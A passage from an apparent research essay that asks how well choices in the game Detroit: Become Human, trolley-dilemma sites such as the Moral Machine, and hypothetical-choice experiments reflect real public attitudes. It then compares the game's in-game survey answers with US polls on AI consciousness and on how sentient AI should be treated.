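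The small survey succeeded because of how it recruited people. Ipsos contacts households by post from a list of addresses, and lends tablets and internet access to those who have none. This reduces the exclusion of people who aren't already online, which a game or website cannot do. Reweighting did not make up for weaker recruitment in the larger surveys. The Facebook survey's weights left out education and race, and it ended up with too many white graduates, but the Census Bureau adjusted for both and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten percentage points.

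### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues used IP addresses to work out where the Moral Machine's users lived. They calculated the nine average marginal component effects (AMCEs) for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 users. An algorithm then merged similar countries into larger and larger groups, which produced three main clusters.

| Cluster | Countries | Preferences compared with the other clusters |
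|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Stronger for staying on course |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and others | Weaker for the young and for people of high status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some places with French influence | Stronger for the young, people of high status, women and the fit; weaker for humans over pets |

These comparisons are relative, and users in the Southern cluster still favored humans over pets. Even in the countries where that preference was weakest, the AMCE was roughly 0.3, which means that users saved the humans about 65% of the time.

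*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) already uses the relative scores of 117 countries for number, age and social status as a benchmark for robots that are run by language models and have to decide whom to help first. It rescales each preference so that the country where it is weakest scores 0 and the country where it is strongest scores 1. Users in the country that scores 0 on age still spared the young well over half the time, so a robot whose designers read 0 as indifference would misrepresent even the people who visited the site.

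National preferences are also related to other characteristics of countries:

- Users in individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving more people, for saving the young and for saving humans over pets.
- In countries with stronger institutions, users were harder on jaywalkers. A rise of one standard deviation in an index of the rule of law went with a rise of 3.4 percentage points in the preference for sparing people who cross legally.
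- Economic inequality went with a stronger preference for saving people of high status.
- Where women have better prospects of health and survival compared with men, users had a stronger preference for saving women.

Awad and colleagues regard these patterns as evidence that the data are sound despite self-selection. They are right that careless clicking would be unlikely to reproduce known cultural differences, but the averages could still be wrong because every country's sample may lean towards young male graduates.

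The countries' clusters also match known cultural groups only loosely. When the researchers divided the countries into nine clusters and compared them with an established map of world cultures, about 59% of countries belonged to the most common cultural group in their cluster. This is far better than chance, but one cluster contains the United States, Britain and Canada along with Vietnam, Tunisia and Qatar. Perhaps the Moral Machine's users in the last three were unusually international. Chance may also contribute. A country with about 100 users supplies only about 200 decisions on humans and pets, so sampling error alone could put its AMCE off by 0.12 in either direction.

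### The same order in 42 countries

A second part of the website, called Classic mode, presented trolley problems without self-driving cars. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analyses three of them, each with five workers in danger. Two are the dilemmas from the virtual reality experiments: Switch, in which saving the five means operating a switch, and Footbridge, in which it means pushing a man. The third, Loop, also has a switch, but the trolley stops only because it hits the one worker on the other track.

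On average across countries, 81% of users accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries, though the percentages varied considerably.

The order of the three percentages is much better evidence about humanity than the percentages themselves. The researchers kept only users who had answered all three dilemmas, so if the site attracted people unusually willing to sacrifice one person for five, this would tend to raise all three percentages without changing their order. The researchers estimate that about a third of the sample were young, college-educated men, and suggest that this may be one reason why as many as half of users would push the man.

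Even the order is open to some doubt, because young graduates with internet access may resemble each other across borders more than their grandparents do. If so, 42 samples of them could make the world look more uniform than it is. Studies of people whom websites miss can address this. *Small-scale utilitarianism* presented trolley problems to a horticultural population in Nicaragua and found high acceptance of sacrificing one person to save more, so people outside the usual samples do not always answer differently.

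Awad and colleagues also found that users accepted sacrifice more often in countries with high "relational mobility", where people can easily make new friends and leave old ones (correlations ranged from 0.56 to 0.67). Earlier experiments had shown that people distrust those who endorse such sacrifices. Losing friends does more harm where they are hard to replace, so people there may avoid saying, or even thinking, that one should push the man. Similar social pressure could affect opinions about AI. Where friends would laugh at someone for worrying about a chatbot's feelings, few people may admit to it.

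The study also gives a reason to avoid comparing only two countries. Earlier research often compared the United States with China or Japan and found a large gap between West and East. These comparisons probably exaggerated the gap, because Americans are among the Westerners most willing to accept sacrifice, and people in China and Japan are among the least willing in Asia. Comparing American and Japanese attitudes to robots could mislead in the same way.

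### Moral consideration for AI across countries

All these dilemmas put people or pets in danger, and there is much less evidence on how moral consideration for machines differs between countries. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* describes research on moral consideration for machines as relatively sparse, and much of it covers a single country. Ladak and colleagues asked only Americans to choose between artificial beings, and the people who judged digital humans were also all American. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* likewise used only US participants and recommends repeating the work elsewhere, because attitudes to AI are known to differ between cultures.

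The Moral Machine's results on pets are a poor substitute for data on robots. Users in the Southern cluster gave humans less priority over pets, possibly because they extend moral consideration widely to anything that is not human. They would then be more generous to robots as well. But they may instead put pets closer to humans because a dog so obviously feels pain and affection, in which case they would give little extra consideration to a robot that may feel nothing. The data cannot distinguish the two explanations.

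Americans who were more familiar with AI rated AI systems higher as moral patients, and familiarity surely varies between countries. Two countries might therefore differ because of their cultures or because more people in one of them use chatbots. A good study would ask about chatbot use as well as attitudes and compare people from each country who have similar experience.

### When the same question means different things

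It is also hard for a cross-national study to ask the same question in every language. The French word *conscience* can mean consciousness or conscience, and so can the Spanish *conciencia*. A Spanish speaker who is asked whether a machine could have *conciencia* may consider whether it could feel pain or whether it could feel guilt. If more people say yes in Madrid than in London, the difference in wording may be the reason.

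Researchers often check a translation by having a second person translate it back into the original language, as Awad and colleagues did with two bilingual speakers for each language. This catches outright mistakes but does not reliably catch double meanings. In a question about machines, the second translator will probably choose "consciousness" as the obvious reading, and the result will match the original English.

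Pictures avoid part of the problem. The Moral Machine showed written descriptions only to users who clicked for them, and the three clusters remained, with small changes, when the researchers excluded these users. The changes mostly affected countries with links to France, so language may partly explain them. Preferences were stronger among users who read the descriptions, perhaps because others could not recognise every character from the pictures alone.

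Questions about robots can be ambiguous even within one language. Someone who says it is wrong to damage a robot may be thinking of the robot or of its owner. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* acknowledges that its short questions could not fully separate the two, although further analysis suggested that concern for owners did not explain the results. That analysis covered only Americans, and people might read the question differently in a country where most robots belong to hospitals or the state.

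People in different countries also use rating scales differently. Suppose respondents in two countries care equally about robots, but those in the first are reluctant to disagree with a statement and so score every item one point higher. Their higher average would wrongly suggest that they care more. But the rise in scores when the robot is described as able to feel would be the same in both countries, because the extra point cancels out.

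### Why relations can survive when levels do not

The same cancellation can protect results from self-selection. Suppose that 40% of the public would spare an android that feels nothing and 60% would spare one that feels pain, while among players the figures are 55% and 75%. Both player figures are 15 points too high, but the difference between them is 20 points in either group. A researcher who studied only players would overestimate how many people would spare an android but correctly estimate how much its ability to feel pain affects their choice.

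In May 2021, for example, the two large vaccine surveys overestimated vaccination in the states by at least as much as they had in March, but they ranked the states far better. Judging by the rank correlations that Bradley and colleagues report, the surveys put about two-thirds of pairs of states in the right order in March and almost nine-tenths in May, compared with the half expected from random ranking. Relations can therefore be unreliable, as they were in March, and so can trends. The surveys' errors grew from a few percentage points in January to 14 and 17 in May, which made vaccination seem to rise faster than it did.

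Correlations are unreliable when self-selection affects the groups differently. Awad and colleagues raise this possibility for their finding on inequality. They suggest that in very unequal countries, the site's users may have been disproportionately people of high status, who spared characters like themselves. The correlation would then reflect who visited the site in each country rather than any effect of inequality on people's values.

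Self-selection can even create a correlation among players between tastes that are unrelated in the public. Suppose that half the public likes androids, half likes shooting games, and the two tastes are unrelated. Out of every 100 people, 25 like both, 25 like only androids, 25 like only shooting games, and 25 like neither. If everyone with at least one of the tastes buys the game, half of the players who like androids also like shooting games, compared with all of the players who don't like androids. Someone who looked only at players could wrongly conclude that liking androids makes people more peaceful.

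Experiments are safer than correlations in this respect. If Quantic Dream randomly gave some players an android with a human face and others the same android with a metal one, both groups would have passed the same filters, and the difference in their choices would show the effect of the face on players. That effect would hold for the public only if the face affected players and non-players about equally. It might not, since devoted fans who spare every android could not treat one with a human face any better. Researchers could test for this by comparing keen players with people who rarely play games. If the face affected both groups equally, it would be more likely to affect people who would never buy the game.

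## Hypothetical choices compared with choices that have consequences

Even if *Detroit*'s players were a random sample of the public, their choices would hurt nobody, and they would give up very little by making them. Economists and psychologists have studied how well such choices match the ones people make when the outcome is real.

### What a real consequence adds

Suppose a nursing home plans to wipe the memory of an old care robot, and a resident's daughter can prevent it. If the robot is imaginary, she only has to say what she would do. If it is real, keeping it may cost her money. If it can also suffer, her decision may harm someone, and she will have to live with being responsible. When she is in front of the robot, she may also feel pity or irritation that she did not foresee. Psychologists call this the hot–cold empathy gap, in which people in a calm state underestimate how much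 strong feelings will change what they want.

People can be kinder or crueller in a hypothetical choice than in one with real consequences. They may be kinder because they don't have to give anything up, or crueller because they aren't thinking of a real victim. Responsibility for a real outcome also makes some people more careful and leads others to avoid deciding at all.

Hypothetical choices can also mislead about a group while being informative about individuals. If everyone promised a charity twice as much as they later gave, the promises would overstate the total but still identify the most generous people. Estimating how many people would protect a machine depends on how well hypothetical choices match real ones on average, while judging one player's attitude depends on whether her answers predict her own conduct.

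### What people say they would pay

Hypothetical bias is the systematic difference between what people say they would do and what they do when the choice is real. Economists mostly measure it in money. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, 2020) pooled 462 observations from 87 valuation studies and found that people overstate what they would pay for a good by a factor of two. At that rate, residents who say they would give ten dollars to save a wetland would give five.

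The size of the bias varies a lot. Across 83 comparisons from 28 studies, the median ratio of stated to actual value was only 1.35, but a few ratios were much higher. The bias is smaller for consumer goods. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2019) analysed 77 studies and found an average bias of 21%, with a larger bias for expensive products and specialty goods.

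They also found more bias in indirect methods, which infer what people would pay from answers such as choices between products, than in asking people directly. Marketing researchers had generally assumed the opposite. So making people choose between options, as games and conjoint experiments do, does not by itself make their answers more realistic.

Protecting an AI system is more like saving a wetland than buying a kettle, because hardly anyone has ever paid for it and agreeing to pay sounds virtuous. If the economists' results apply to AI systems, the bias is probably closer to a factor of two than to 21%.

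People also overstate what they would pay to spare someone else pain. *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) includes an experiment in which 20 people made real choices between money and sparing a stranger electric shocks, and 26 others imagined the same situation. Those who imagined it said they would give up more money than the others actually gave up. The stranger was working for the researchers, who excluded another four people for seriously doubting that the set-up was real.

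In all of these studies, being kind costs the chooser money. Experiments modelled on the trolley problem remove that cost, and the chooser decides only which others get hurt.

### Five mice or one

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, asked 208 students at Ghent University in Belgium to rate from 1 to 5 how appropriate it would be to sacrifice a person to save more people in each of ten hypothetical dilemmas. One to two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory and made a similar choice about mice. Fifteen others did not come, and one withdrew on seeing the equipment.

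An electroshock machine was connected to two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. An experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse was actually shocked. A separate group of 83 students rated the ten dilemmas, then read a description of the mice and said whether they would press the button.

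Students who faced real mice pressed the button 84% of the time, while only 66% of those who imagined the mice said they would. Students' ratings of the ten dilemmas predicted the hypothetical choice. Each extra point of support for sacrifice multiplied the odds of pressing by 2.14, which would raise a 66% probability to 81%. For the real choice the multiplier was 1.35, which would raise an 84% probability to 88%, and this smaller effect could easily be due to chance. Measures of empathy, psychopathy and enjoyment of hard thinking didn't predict the real choice either.

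The ratings did predict how students felt. For each extra point of support for sacrifice, students reported 0.6 points less doubt about their decision and 0.7 points less discomfort on a seven-point scale. Among those who pressed the button, students who had supported sacrifice more strongly also pressed it faster.

Students may have suspected a trick, since many people know of earlier experiments with fake shocks. On average they were 55% sure that no shocks would follow, but their average discomfort was 5.3 out of 7. Only 12 were completely sure there would be no shocks, and removing them from the analysis did not change the results.

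### Objections and the authors' reply

Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour. Evans and Brandt (2019) object that the original analysis never compared the two multipliers. One result can be statistically significant and another not, even when they differ only by chance. Evans and Brandt tested the difference and found that it was not significant.

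In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (2019), Bostyn and Roets accept that their study had too few students who only imagined the mice to settle whether the link is weaker for real choices. They compare the combined analysis to testing a useless cancer drug, pooling the data with a few patients on effective radiotherapy, and concluding that the treatments work equally well. But they maintain that their sample of real choices gave them at least a 97% chance of detecting a link as strong as the one for imaginary mice.

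That figure looks too high. The published numbers for the real choice imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes 2.14. The interval is wide partly because only about 30 students left the shock on the five mice, too few to show much about who refuses. Evans and Brandt are therefore right that the experiment does not establish a difference. It did not find a link with real behaviour, but it could have missed one.

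Students had separately rated how appropriate it would be to sacrifice someone and how appropriate it would be not to. Plunkett and Greene (2019) criticise Bostyn and colleagues for entering the two ratings separately into their analysis. Because the real choice was between these two options, Plunkett and Greene subtract one rating from the other. The resulting score predicts the real choice slightly better, with a multiplier of 1.56 and a *p*-value of 0.077, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

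Bostyn and Roets reply that subtraction discards information, because a student who finds both options acceptable gets the same score as one who finds neither acceptable. They add that their conclusion would change little if the true effect were small rather than zero.

The behavioural measure also has a reliability problem. The ten ratings were fairly consistent with one another, but each student decided only once whether to press the button. A single decision depends on mood, distraction and what happens in those 20 seconds, so even an excellent measure of someone's principles would predict it imperfectly.

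The victims also differed, since the ten dilemmas were about people, and most people would put a mouse and a person in different moral categories. Bostyn and colleagues answer that the ratings did predict choices about imaginary mice, and that students' empathy for animals did not affect the results. This is a good answer to the claim that the ratings have no bearing on mice, but it still relies on comparing two groups, and the study was too small to make that comparison precisely.

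Another mismatch is that the ratings recorded what students considered appropriate, and people sometimes do what they consider wrong. This can't be the whole explanation, because the ratings did predict what students said they would do with imaginary mice. But judgement and action have differed in other experiments. In one by Gold, Pulford and Colman, people could sacrifice one child's meal to save five other children's, either by clicking a switch or by dragging the child's photograph into the path of the threat. Fewer people thought it was permissible to drag the photograph than to click the switch, but there was no significant difference in how many did each.

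Plunkett and Greene also think that trolley dilemmas shouldn't be judged by how well they predict behaviour. Psychologists use these dilemmas to study why the same person approves of turning a trolley with a switch but disapproves of pushing a man in front of it, and the contrast would be informative even if everyone answered alike. Bostyn and Roets agree that the dilemmas can be valuable without predicting behaviour, not least because people judge each other's character by their answers.

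This defence supports the use of game data in one respect. Someone who would not pay to preserve an old robot may still sincerely think that companies should have to, just as people who rarely give to charity vote for taxes that help the poor. For a question about what the law should require, her judgement may matter more than what she does herself. But a game usually records only what players had their characters do, not what they think anyone should do, so researchers still have to infer the judgement.

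### When stakes reduce willingness to act

In 2014, Gold, Colman and Pulford found the opposite effect to the mouse experiment, using meals for children at an orphanage in Uganda. British and Chinese participants decided whether to make one child lose a meal so that five others would not. Some participants made the decision for real, and others predicted what they would do.

| Choice | Said they would act | Acted | Difference (percentage points) |
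|---|---|---|---|
| Students in Ghent: shock one mouse to spare five | 66% | 84% | +18 |
| British participants: cost one child a meal to save five meals | 91% | 80% | −11 |
| Chinese participants: cost one child a meal to save five meals | 73% | 49% | −24 |

Real consequences made people more willing to sacrifice one for five in the first row, and less willing in the other two. The different victims may explain this, since people may hesitate more to single out a child than a mouse. Bostyn and Roets point to other differences. The children would not have received these meals without the experiment, so they gained overall whatever participants decided. They were also on another continent and would not get the meals for weeks, while the mice were in the room.

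British participants chose to act more often than Chinese participants in both the hypothetical and the real choices, but the gap was 18 points in the hypothetical choices and 31 in the real ones. So even the differences between countries on a dilemma site might change in size if the choices were real.

### Shocks to people

A later experiment, reported in *Beyond Hypotheticals* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2024), used human victims and real pain. The 438 participants first answered hypothetical dilemmas, including one about a general who could bomb a terrorist hideout but would also hit a nearby kindergarten. Two weeks later, each participant entered a room where three people sat with electrodes on their wrists. Two of them would get a painful but safe shock unless the participant redirected it to the third.

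In one version, participants had to walk up to the third person, look them in the eye and press a button on their shoulder to redirect the shock. In another, they could redirect it from a distance. This difference did not affect what they chose, even though people in hypothetical dilemmas object far more to pushing a man than to operating a switch.

This time the hypothetical answers did predict behaviour. The later version of the paper, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, adds a second study, for a total of 794 participants, and calls the prediction moderate. In an essay about the research, *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest". Either way, someone who knew a participant's hypothetical answers could guess their real choice better than chance but would often be wrong.

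After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again, and 35% of the 438 switched. Bostyn writes that knowing the first decision gave no information about the second. Even if the two choices were unrelated, 65% of participants could repeat their choice simply because one option was much more popular. If a share *p* of participants choose that option each time, and the choices are unrelated, the share who switch is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which equals 35% when *p* is about 77%.

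Attitudes are supposed to be fairly stable, but someone with a stable attitude can still choose differently when the circumstances change. Many participants switched mainly because they wanted to share the pain fairly, and by the second round some of the people in the chairs had already been shocked. A participant who shocks the one person first and the pair second may believe both times that everyone should take a turn. Someone who inferred her attitude from the first choice alone would think she wanted to minimise the number of shocks.

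Some of the stated reasons also did not fit the usual choice between minimising harm and refusing to cause it. Some participants thought pain is easier to bear in company, so they let the pair suffer together. Others did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim and left the outcome to fate. In a dataset of choices, both groups would look the same as people who object on principle to harming anyone.

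### Why the two experiments differ

The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The mouse experiment found a weak positive link that could have been due to chance, and the later one found a link that its lead author calls very modest. If the true link is small, the mouse experiment could easily have missed it with 192 participants, while the later one was more likely to find it with 438. The difference in victims may also matter, because answers to dilemmas about harming people should predict harm to people better than harm to mice.

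There is also evidence from choices about real money. For *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) recruited 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier. This time, the trolleys were heading for bags of money, and participants could pull a lever to divert them to a side track, where they would destroy other bags instead. Each bag was another participant's one-dollar bonus. The 15 scenarios had different numbers of bags, and Dickinson picked one at random to carry out.

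People who had always saved the larger number of lives in the dilemmas many years earlier were 13 percentage points more likely to always save the larger number of bonuses. But some scenarios had bonuses on only one track, so saving them required attention more than moral principle. In scenarios where someone had to lose money either way, the difference was 7 points and could have been due to chance. People who did well on puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong also chose more consistently, although the 13-point difference remained after Dickinson adjusted for this.

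The later studies suggest that a person's hypothetical choices are weak evidence of what that person will really choose, and that they are more useful when there are several from each person. The studies don't show that the averages are accurate, because hypothetical answers can help predict who will act even when far more or far fewer people act than said they would.

### What this means for choices in games

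A choice in a game has fewer consequences than any of the real choices in these experiments. Players can replay many scenes and choose again, so they can treat their first decision as provisional. Some choices do remove content. A player who lets Kara die misses the rest of her scenes in that playthrough, and one who grants Chloe's request for freedom loses her company in the menu. But no choice harms anyone, although it may upset the player.

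Losing content is a real consequence for players, but the game's writers decide which option leads to it. If an android returns in later chapters only when the player spares it, she sees more of the game by sparing it. Protecting a real AI system would more often mean giving up money or convenience. Sparing the android is therefore weak evidence that a player would make that sacrifice, and the share of players who spare it probably overstates how many people would.

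In other scenes, players are crueller because there is no victim. Some players in Lagrange's survey turned away from the android child Alice on their second playthrough to find out what happened next. Presumably few of them would reject a real child for that reason. Someone who took those choices as evidence of the players' attitudes would greatly underestimate how much they care about a being they believe can suffer.

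Analysts therefore have no general correction to apply to the percentages from a game. Halving them would be roughly right if players overstated their kindness by as much as people overstate what they would pay for a public good, but badly wrong if players were treating androids cruelly only because no one could be hurt. The mouse experiment alone would suggest adding 18 points to the share who sacrifice one to save five, and the meal experiment would suggest subtracting 11 or 24.

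Game choices may be better evidence of how people feel than of what they would do. In the mouse experiment, the ratings predicted doubt and discomfort even where they failed to predict the decision. Similarly, a player who hates shooting an android might feel uneasy about switching off a machine she believes is sentient, but still do it because her employer tells her to. This is a guess based on one experiment about mice. Researchers could test it by asking players how they felt after each choice and comparing their answers with how they feel about a real decision.

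Researchers could also measure how much a real cost changes the choice itself. They could give all players a five-dollar bonus and randomly divide them into two groups. In the first group, sparing the android would take two dollars from the bonus. Players in the second group would keep the full five dollars but say whether they would spare the android if it cost them two dollars. If 70% of the second group said they would spare it and 45% of the first group did, the hypothetical bias for that scene would be 25 percentage points. In both groups, the game would have to save automatically and prevent players from reloading, so that nobody could try both options before deciding.

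Adding a victim to an experiment is much harder than giving participants something to lose. The mouse experiment needed no actual suffering because students thought the shocks might be real, and they already knew that a shocked mouse feels pain. A participant who is told that a chatbot may suffer has no such knowledge about chatbots, and may delete it because she does not believe what she was told.

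## Players' answers compared with public opinion surveys

*Detroit: Become Human* also surveys players' opinions directly through Chloe, the android in the main menu, and a few of her questions resemble ones that pollsters have asked the public. Similar answers from players and the public would be some evidence that the game's data reflect wider attitudes, but different answers could be due to differences in either the respondents or the questions.

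### Chloe's survey

According to Quantic Dream, Chloe has 13 questions, ten that players can answer during the story and three that they can answer only after finishing it. Answering is optional, and Chloe asks a question on three successive visits to the menu before moving on to another. The studio says it has collected millions of answers, but each player can give up to 13, so a million answers could come from fewer than 80,000 people. The studio knows only the country where each person plays, so it could compare France with Japan but could not reweight the answers by age or sex.

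GamingPH's *Detroit Become Human Survey Results* (2018) lists the percentages for the first ten questions as of 21 June 2018, about a month after the game's release. It shows that 71% of players thought machines could one day develop consciousness, 13% did not, and 16% didn't know. Just before the release, CGMagazine's *In-game Survey Gives Glimpse at Acceptance to Robot Filled Future* had reported some answers from the only people who then had the game, mostly reviewers and YouTubers.

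| Chloe's question | Yes, before release | Yes, by 21 June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Would you consider a relationship with an android that looks human? | 63% | 65% |
| Would you let an android take care of your children? | 50% | 50% |
| Would you let a machine operate on you in an emergency? | 79% | 73% |
| Could technology become a threat to mankind? | 79% | 72% |

The differences on the last two questions could be due to chance. The game does not show how many people have answered, and with 200 early respondents the margin of error would be about six points. CGMagazine also reported the last result as agreement that machines "will" become a threat, but the question was whether technology could become one. Its writer guessed that the early respondents were writers because a quarter of them would take pen and paper to a desert island, but 21% of ordinary players later made the same choice.

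The June figures come from a small part of the game's eventual audience. Quantic Dream announced 1.5 million players some months after the launch, a tenth of the 15 million copies sold by January 2026. Early buyers paid full price and had often been waiting for the game, while many later ones bought it at a discount. If the percentages are running totals, they also understate any difference between early and later players. For example, if 71% of the first 1.5 million players had said yes to machine consciousness and the total for all 15 million were now 62%, the later players would have averaged 61%.

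A drift like this could mean that the game had begun to attract different people, or that similar people had changed their minds since chatbots became common. Chloe also asks whether players believe in God and how many hours a day they use electronic devices, and the answers could help to distinguish these explanations. If the answers about God also shifted, the audience had probably changed, but a change of opinion would be more likely if only the answers about machines shifted. A lack of drift would show that early and later players were alike, but both groups could still differ from the public.

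The question about God also provides a rare way to check whether players resemble the public. By June 2018, 45% of players had said they did not believe in God. Many countries have good surveys of religious belief, so the studio could compare its French players with the French public, much as researchers compared vaccine surveys with official counts. A large gap would suggest that players' other answers may not represent the public either, though a small gap would not prove that they do.

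Playing the game may change players' answers, since Chloe usually asks her questions after they have completed a few chapters. On Boch's scale from 0 (no) to 2 (yes), the 2018 players averaged 1.26 on childcare and 1.58 on machine consciousness. After playing two chapters, Boch's students moved from 0.54 to 1.11 on childcare and from 1.06 to 1.29 on consciousness. That is about four-fifths of the way to the players' average on childcare, but less than half of the way on consciousness. The remaining difference may come from longer play or from the kind of person who buys the game. Thirty-five students are too few to support a firmer conclusion, but the comparison suggests that the players' answers partly result from the story.

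### What the public believes about today's AI

None of Chloe's first ten questions is about whether any existing machine is conscious, so the surveys are the only evidence on that point. The Sentience Institute, an American think tank, has asked about it since 2021 in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. In the main sample of 1,099 US adults surveyed in November and December 2024, 17% believed that sentient robots or AIs already exist, 45% did not, and 38% were not sure (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*). The institute also ran a wave in 2025 (Pauketat, 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary*).

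In May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues instead asked 825 US adults for the probability that some AI system already had subjective experience. They recruited respondents through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The median answer was 5% and the average was 16%. The median rose to 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100. The 582 AI researchers in the same study gave similar forecasts, with medians of 1% for 2024 and 70% for 2100.

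By contrast, University of Waterloo's *Is AI Conscious?* reports that two-thirds of 300 people surveyed in the United States thought tools like ChatGPT had "some degree of consciousness". Those who used ChatGPT more attributed more consciousness to it. The three findings conflict less than they seem to. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that a chatbot feels something would probably answer "no" or "not sure" in AIMS, but might put the chatbot slightly above zero on a scale of consciousness. In Dreksler and colleagues' data, at least half of those asked gave a probability of 5% or more, which a careless headline could report as "half of Americans think AI may be conscious".

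Polls from 2026 are less informative than their titles suggest. Verasight's *Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings* (2026) reports that 68% of 1,000 US adults surveyed in May agreed that "non-human entities (e.g., animals, nature, or robots)" experience feelings. Someone who is sure that dogs feel and robots don't could easily agree, so the figure is almost no evidence of what people think about robots.

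The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) asked what generative AI can do rather than what it feels. Only 20.2% of Americans said that it can distinguish right from wrong. In Ladak and colleagues' experiment, acting on moral judgements was the feature that most increased moral consideration. The androids in *Detroit* can plainly distinguish right from wrong, which most Americans do not think generative AI can do. Players' kindness to the androids is therefore a poor guide to how people would treat a chatbot.

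### What people think a sentient AI would be owed

Surveys also ask people to suppose that an AI is sentient, as players do in the game's story. Respondents' answers depend on that supposition, and are much more generous to AI than beliefs about present systems would suggest.

In 2023, 71% of AIMS respondents agreed that sentient AIs deserve to be treated with respect, but only 38% supported legal rights for them (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024, *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*). Since 85% thought that AIs should remain subservient to humans, many people must want AIs to be both respected and subordinate.

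Dreksler and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked about an AI that respondents were confident had subjective experience. More people agreed than disagreed that it should be respected, legally protected and cared for like a pet. About half (49%) supported "computing rights", such as access to energy and updates. Civil and political rights, such as voting, were among the least popular. Support for protecting such systems was much lower than for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to that for protecting businesses.

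One of the survey questions asked whether sentient machines' welfare deserves protection "for their own sake", which comes unusually close to asking about moral status itself. The public was largely divided. A person can support respect for sentient machines because rudeness coarsens people, or support legal protection because machines are expensive. The phrase "for their own sake" excludes those reasons and seems to reduce support.

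Respondents also said how confident they would have to be that an AI had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration. The median answer was 67%, while the median forecast is lower even for 2100, at 60%. This suggests that most people do not think they owe today's systems moral consideration on the basis of subjective experience, although comparing medians doesn't show how many respondents' forecasts reach their own thresholds.

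*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) asked 589 US adults, also from Prolific, about specific ways of treating AI. Each participant rated 12 actions from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), and only about 70 people rated each action. Being consistently rude to a voice assistant scored 2.82. Deleting an AI companion that says it has feelings and asks not to be "killed" scored 4.75, on the acceptable side of neutral. Shutting down an organisation's AI that claims to be conscious and asks to continue existing scored 5.24.

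Eriksson and colleagues call it a paradox that people extend courtesy to AI but would let it be destroyed. The two attitudes conflict only if participants believed the AI's claims about its feelings. The descriptions include those claims but leave its actual feelings open. A participant who took the claims for a program's output could consistently approve of deletion, and could still object to rudeness if they think insulting an assistant is a bad habit. The ratings might have been much lower if the researchers had written that the AI really was conscious.

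### The closest pairs of questions

The game figures below come from players around the world, while all the surveys cover US adults.

| In the game | In a survey | Differences in wording | Differences in date and population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could machines one day develop consciousness? Yes 71%, no 13%, don't know 16% | AIMS: are sentient robots or AIs possible? Yes 35%, no 25%, not sure 40% | "Consciousness" against "sentient"; "machines" against "robots/AIs"; "one day" appears only in the game | June 2018 against late 2024; players against 1,099 adults from online panels |
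| The same question | YouGov: how likely is it that some AI systems will eventually develop consciousness? Six answers, none above 28% | Yes or no against degrees of likelihood; "machines" against "some AI systems" | June 2018 against April 2025; players against 3,516 adults |
| The same question | Dreksler and colleagues: how likely is it that AI will never have subjective experience? Median 25%, average 37% | Yes or no against a probability; "consciousness" against a defined term; the survey asks about "never" | June 2018 against May 2024; players against 825 adults from Prolific |
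| Could technology become a threat to mankind? Yes 72% | Quinnipiac: how concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? Very or somewhat 73% | All technology against AI; any threat against a threat to survival; belief against concern | June 2018 against September 2026; players against adults nationally |
| Would you consider a relationship with an android that looks human? Yes 65% | Eriksson and colleagues: is a romantic relationship with an AI robot unnatural? 97% ticked this | Own willingness against a judgement; any relationship against a romantic one; human looks specified only in the game | June 2018 against 2025; players against about 70 adults from Prolific |
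| Chloe asks to leave: a large majority let her go, and the alternative erased her memory | Eriksson and colleagues: deleting a companion that asks not to be "killed" scores 4.75 out of 7 for acceptability | Own choice against a judgement; freedom or memory loss against deletion; a familiar character against one sentence | 2018 to 2021 against 2025; players who finished the game against about 70 adults from Prolific |
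| The same choice | AIMS: should sentient AIs have legal rights? 38% in favour | One character's request against rights for all; own choice against a law | 2018 to 2021 against 2023; players who finished against adults from online panels |

YouGov's *How likely do you think it is that some artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) is the closest in wording to Chloe's question. However, a player who thinks conscious machines are possible but unlikely can truthfully answer "yes" to Chloe, while YouGov's scale lets them express their doubt.

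Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival, and 72% of players had seen a possible threat from technology. This similarity is among the least informative. "Technology" includes nuclear weapons, which should increase agreement, but the players answered four years before the release of ChatGPT, which may have reduced it. These effects could cancel out and leave the percentages almost equal. Similarly, 71% of players think machines could become conscious and 71% of Americans think sentient AIs deserve respect, but these are different attitudes.

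### Which differences come from the people and which from the questions

On machine consciousness, 71% of players and 35% of AIMS respondents said yes, but much of this gap concerns people without a firm view, so it is weaker evidence that players differ from the public than it first appears. Among those who gave a definite answer, 85% of players and 58% of AIMS respondents said yes, which reduces the gap from 36 points to about 26. If every unsure AIMS respondent had said yes, the AIMS figure would have been 75%.

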